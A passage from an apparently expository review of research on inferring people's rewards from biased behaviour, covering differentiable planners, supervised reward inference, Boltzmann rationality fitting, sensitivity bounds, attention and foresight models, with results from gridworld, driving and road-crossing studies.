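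In the appendix's test of how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved, joint training from a random start did best for all twelve demonstrators, even though its inferred rewards were useless. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the optimal-start algorithm. The exact planner did worst, at 25.7%, although its rewards for that agent were nearly perfect. (High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good.) Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this result, which means that an observer can't rely on predictive accuracy to detect a bad reward.

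### Leaving out the planner

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid planning inside a network, which may be the weak point, by training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They call this approach supervised reward inference. Like Shah and colleagues' known-rewards algorithm, it requires a set of tasks for which both the behaviour and the rewards are known. An encoder summarises a few trajectories as a list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to predict the reward of any given state. Training minimises the squared error of those predictions.

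With enough data, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward among people who behave the same way. Suppose that 70% of the people in the training data who always go to the café prefer it, valuing the café at 2 and the library at 1, while the other 30% are short-sighted people who prefer the library, with those values reversed. For the next person who always goes to the café, the method would predict 1.7 for the café and 1.3 for the library. It cannot distinguish the two groups by their behaviour, and its prediction appropriately reflects that uncertainty.

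Schwarzer and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best possible inference as the training data grow, if the new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. The method achieved nearly the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. They also applied it to continuous problems in Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that Glazer and colleagues used. Shah and colleagues' planner could not have handled these problems because it required a grid.

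These results support the view that the differentiable planner limited the earlier method. But supervised reward inference outputs a reward without identifying the demonstrator's bias, so it offers no basis for correcting mistakes that differ from those in the training data. It also relies even more heavily on known rewards, which are easy to get from simulations but hard to get from people.

### What if the observer has the right model?

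Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an observer could gain from a perfect model of the bias. They noted that Shah and colleagues had found only a limited benefit, which they attributed to the neural network. Chan and colleagues instead used exact planning and exact Bayesian inference on small test problems.

They produced biases by changing one part of the standard equation that defines the optimal values Q∗. Lowering γ makes the person short-sighted, and replacing the maximum with a softer average adds noise. Raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling changes how predictable the world seems to the person. If a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise has one other outcome, someone with n = 2 believes it succeeds 94% of the time. Other changes make people optimistic, averse to losses, or concerned only with the best moment of an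 experience.

In 20 random decision problems with ten states each, the observer had to identify which of 64 possible reward functions was correct from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. Optimism helped most, followed by the setting n = 0.1, which describes someone who thinks the world is much more random than it is.

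A bias helps with inferring rewards if it makes people with different rewards behave differently. In a small gridworld, a rational agent took a detour to a reward of 4 whether a nearer cell was worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted agent went to the nearer cell only when it was worth 1, so its choice revealed that cell's value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving with four possible reward functions, where both the planning and the inference had to be approximate. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward) was 1.38 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 for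 five and 0.69 for three, which correspond to probabilities of 25%, 44% and 50%. Guessing among the four rewards would give 25%.

Bias can also make a person's choices less informative. At the lunchtime junction, someone who looks only one step ahead goes to the café however much they value the library, so even an observer with a perfect model learns nothing about the library from those trips. Chan and colleagues likewise found that extreme bias settings often made inference worse.

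Using the wrong model is much worse. Assuming Boltzmann behaviour when the person had a different bias could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour would. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the short-sighted person at the junction is a library-lover or a café-lover. After 20 trips to the café, the right model would still give even odds, but the Boltzmann model with η = 1 gives odds of nearly 50 million to one in favour of the café-lover.

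A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann behaviour. This was also true when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon. These results support building in a particular type of bias, but the observer still has to know which type to use. The demonstrators were all simulated. Chan and colleagues also say that benefiting from someone's irrationality, as opposed to limiting the harm from it, still requires a precise model.

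### Fitting only the rationality coefficient

A more modest approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and measure how reliable each person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this with calibration tasks in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They told the person what reward to pursue, observed their behaviour and chose the Boltzmann coefficient that made that behaviour most probable. They then used the same coefficient to infer unknown rewards.

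They compared fitting the coefficient with fixing it at 1 and with using a perfect model of the bias. In simulated gridworlds, the observer saw five responses on each of four calibration tasks and five more on the new task. Fitting the coefficient helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or cared only about peak rewards, but not when the person was optimistic. It often did much worse than the perfect model.

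Whether the coefficient helps depends partly on how well it transfers between tasks. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting value was similar for all the reward functions, so a value calibrated on some tasks was useful for others. For optimistic people, it varied much more. Inference could still fail even when the coefficient was stable and the model fitted well. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the short-sighted behaviour well, but about equally well for all the candidate rewards, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

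Ghosal and colleagues also show that overestimating someone's reliability is worse than underestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient η rises. In the original lunchtime example, the probability that someone who prefers the library makes one trip to the café is 31% with η = 1 and 2% with η = 5. An observer who assumes the higher value will therefore rule out the true reward too quickly. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever coefficient the observer assumes.

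They then tested seven people on five reward functions each, using four to fit the coefficient and the fifth to test the inference. The participants steered through a grid with slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting the coefficient improved the rewards inferred from steering but made little difference to those inferred from route choices, which people got nearly right anyway. Fitting helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of question to ask.

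This experiment tests across several tasks whether information about a person's planning, learned from known rewards, carries over to another reward. However, the coefficient cannot capture the direction of people's errors, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned reward outside an experiment.

### How accurate does the model need to be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one pessimistic and one optimistic result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

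The pessimistic result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, and a person is unlikely to behave like this. In one example, actions run from 0 to 1, and for certain rewards the demonstrator is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the one observed action. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes the overall distribution of actions but completely changes which reward best explains the observed one.

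The optimistic result excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly speaking, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π∗(·|s) ‖ π̃(·|s))]

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward and θ∗ the true one. The demonstrator's policy is π∗ and the assumed policy is π̃, both evaluated at the true reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

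The bound is reassuring only if the assumed model is close to how the person actually behaves. In the earlier example with a two-step delay, a person with a later reward of 3 waited 44% of the time, while an observer who ignored discounting would have predicted 88%. This model error is large, so inferring a reward of 0.75 instead of 3 does not contradict the theorem.

Hong and colleagues also derived a bound on the divergence that results from assuming the wrong discount factor, but it can be too loose to be of practical use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50. The theorem also assumes that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely, and they give a simple navigation problem where the concavity assumption fails.

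The experiments were more informative about typical errors. In three gridworlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often moves would slip. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in the gridworlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained one network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. The observer inferred the pad's location using a model that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred location fell as the human policy's share of the mixture increased.

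Hong and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Chan and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Chan and colleagues looked at large errors in the model and used log loss, which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues looked mainly at what happens as the model approaches the truth, and measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Their test with people shows that a better model improves the inference, but that model was learned by copying human play on the landing task itself, so the test doesn't show whether an observer could learn such a model from other tasks.

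### Estimating attention, memory and foresight

Recent work mostly starts from a psychological theory of a particular limitation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models drivers who pay attention to only some of the objects around them. Before setting off, the driver chooses a set of objects C to notice, with probability proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ_i λ_i n_i(C))

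V(C) is the reward the driver would actually get by planning as if only those objects existed. |C| is the number of objects, which represents mental effort, and n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i. The weight λ_i is the bias, so someone with a negative weight for ice tends to overlook it even when it matters.

The observer knows the rewards and looks for the weights that best explain the behaviour across several scenarios. In one test, each of 1,000 simulated drivers made 125 trips in 25 small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

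Noticing a parked car can matter so much that a bias has no visible effect. A driver who hits one loses 100 points and ends the trip, missing the 100 points for reaching the goal. A bias weight of −50 is too small to offset that loss of 200, so a driver with that weight notices the car just as reliably as one with no bias. A driver who hits a cone loses only 10 points, so a bias about cones does change behaviour. A bias may therefore be hardest to detect in situations where people have the strongest reason to overcome it.

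The same paper includes a case where IRL can't reproduce the biased behaviour by changing the reward. A driver who tended to ignore ice drove over two patches about equally often. The researchers fitted an IRL model to 100 of these trips, adjusting the noise level, the discount factor and a bonus for ice. The best-fitting model's behaviour was much noisier than the driver's, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal and mostly visited only the first patch. In the delayed-reward example, the biased and unbiased explanations made identical predictions, but here the driver's behaviour could count against the unbiased explanation, although only among the rewards that the researchers allowed.

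They also recovered attention weights in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers. The other cars in the scenes followed the paths of real vehicles. They left testing on people, and inferring rewards and biases together, to future work.

Some situations reveal a bias better than others, so an experimenter might deliberately choose the more revealing ones. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) do this in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using a planning game in which players pay to uncover the rewards on a branching tree and then choose a path. They want to find out how many steps ahead a player looks and how many uncovered rewards the player can remember. For each tree, they calculate the expected information gain, which is how much watching someone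 play would reduce their uncertainty about these two quantities, on average.

If a player is equally likely to look one, two or three steps ahead, the initial uncertainty about how far they look is 1.58 bits. A tree with only two levels has no third step, so it can at best separate players who look one step ahead from everyone else, which provides 0.92 bits of information. A deeper tree could distinguish all three, but larger trees take much longer to analyse.

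Dubey and colleagues used simulated players and found that no single tree was best for every purpose. They also trained a neural network to approximate the calculation, and it ranked the trees in nearly the same order with much less computation. The approach resembles active IRL, where the learner chooses environments to reveal an uncertain reward, but here the rewards are known and the uncertainty is about the planner.

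### People crossing roads and overtaking

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred the reward and an aspect of the planner together, using records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They cite earlier work by Barnes and colleagues, who found that a ten-step horizon predicted real route choices at least as well as an unlimited one. That work used the same horizon for everyone, whereas Kim and colleagues wanted to let it vary from moment to moment.

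Their method extends adversarial IRL (AIRL). It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. A router network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. On the highway, the policies added up reward over spans of between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The table shows the percentage of people's actions that each method predicted correctly in situations held back from training.

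| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One planning depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Mix of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Limiting foresight improved the predictions, and letting it vary improved them further. Direct imitation was still more accurate, as expected of a method trained only to predict actions. On the highway, a simple rule based on time to collision did equally well.

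It is less clear whether the method improved the inferred rewards. Their correlation with standard AIRL's rewards was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better for crossing (0.80 to 0.85) and about equally well for overtaking. So the more realistic planner seems to have changed the predicted behaviour much more than the reward. As in Shah and colleagues' experiment, better predictions do not establish that the reward is right.

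Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires. People whose depth varied less tended to be more anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but this correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive people tended to change their depth more when another vehicle was close. With the same control, this correlation was 0.42 for overtaking but weaker and not significant for crossing. The highway measure also varied considerably between training runs.

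They suggest testing the inferred depth by deliberately changing people's foresight, for instance by putting them under time pressure. Researchers could also test the inferred rewards by comparing them with each game's fixed rule for awarding points, although players may also have cared about things that earned no points, such as avoiding a frightening near miss.
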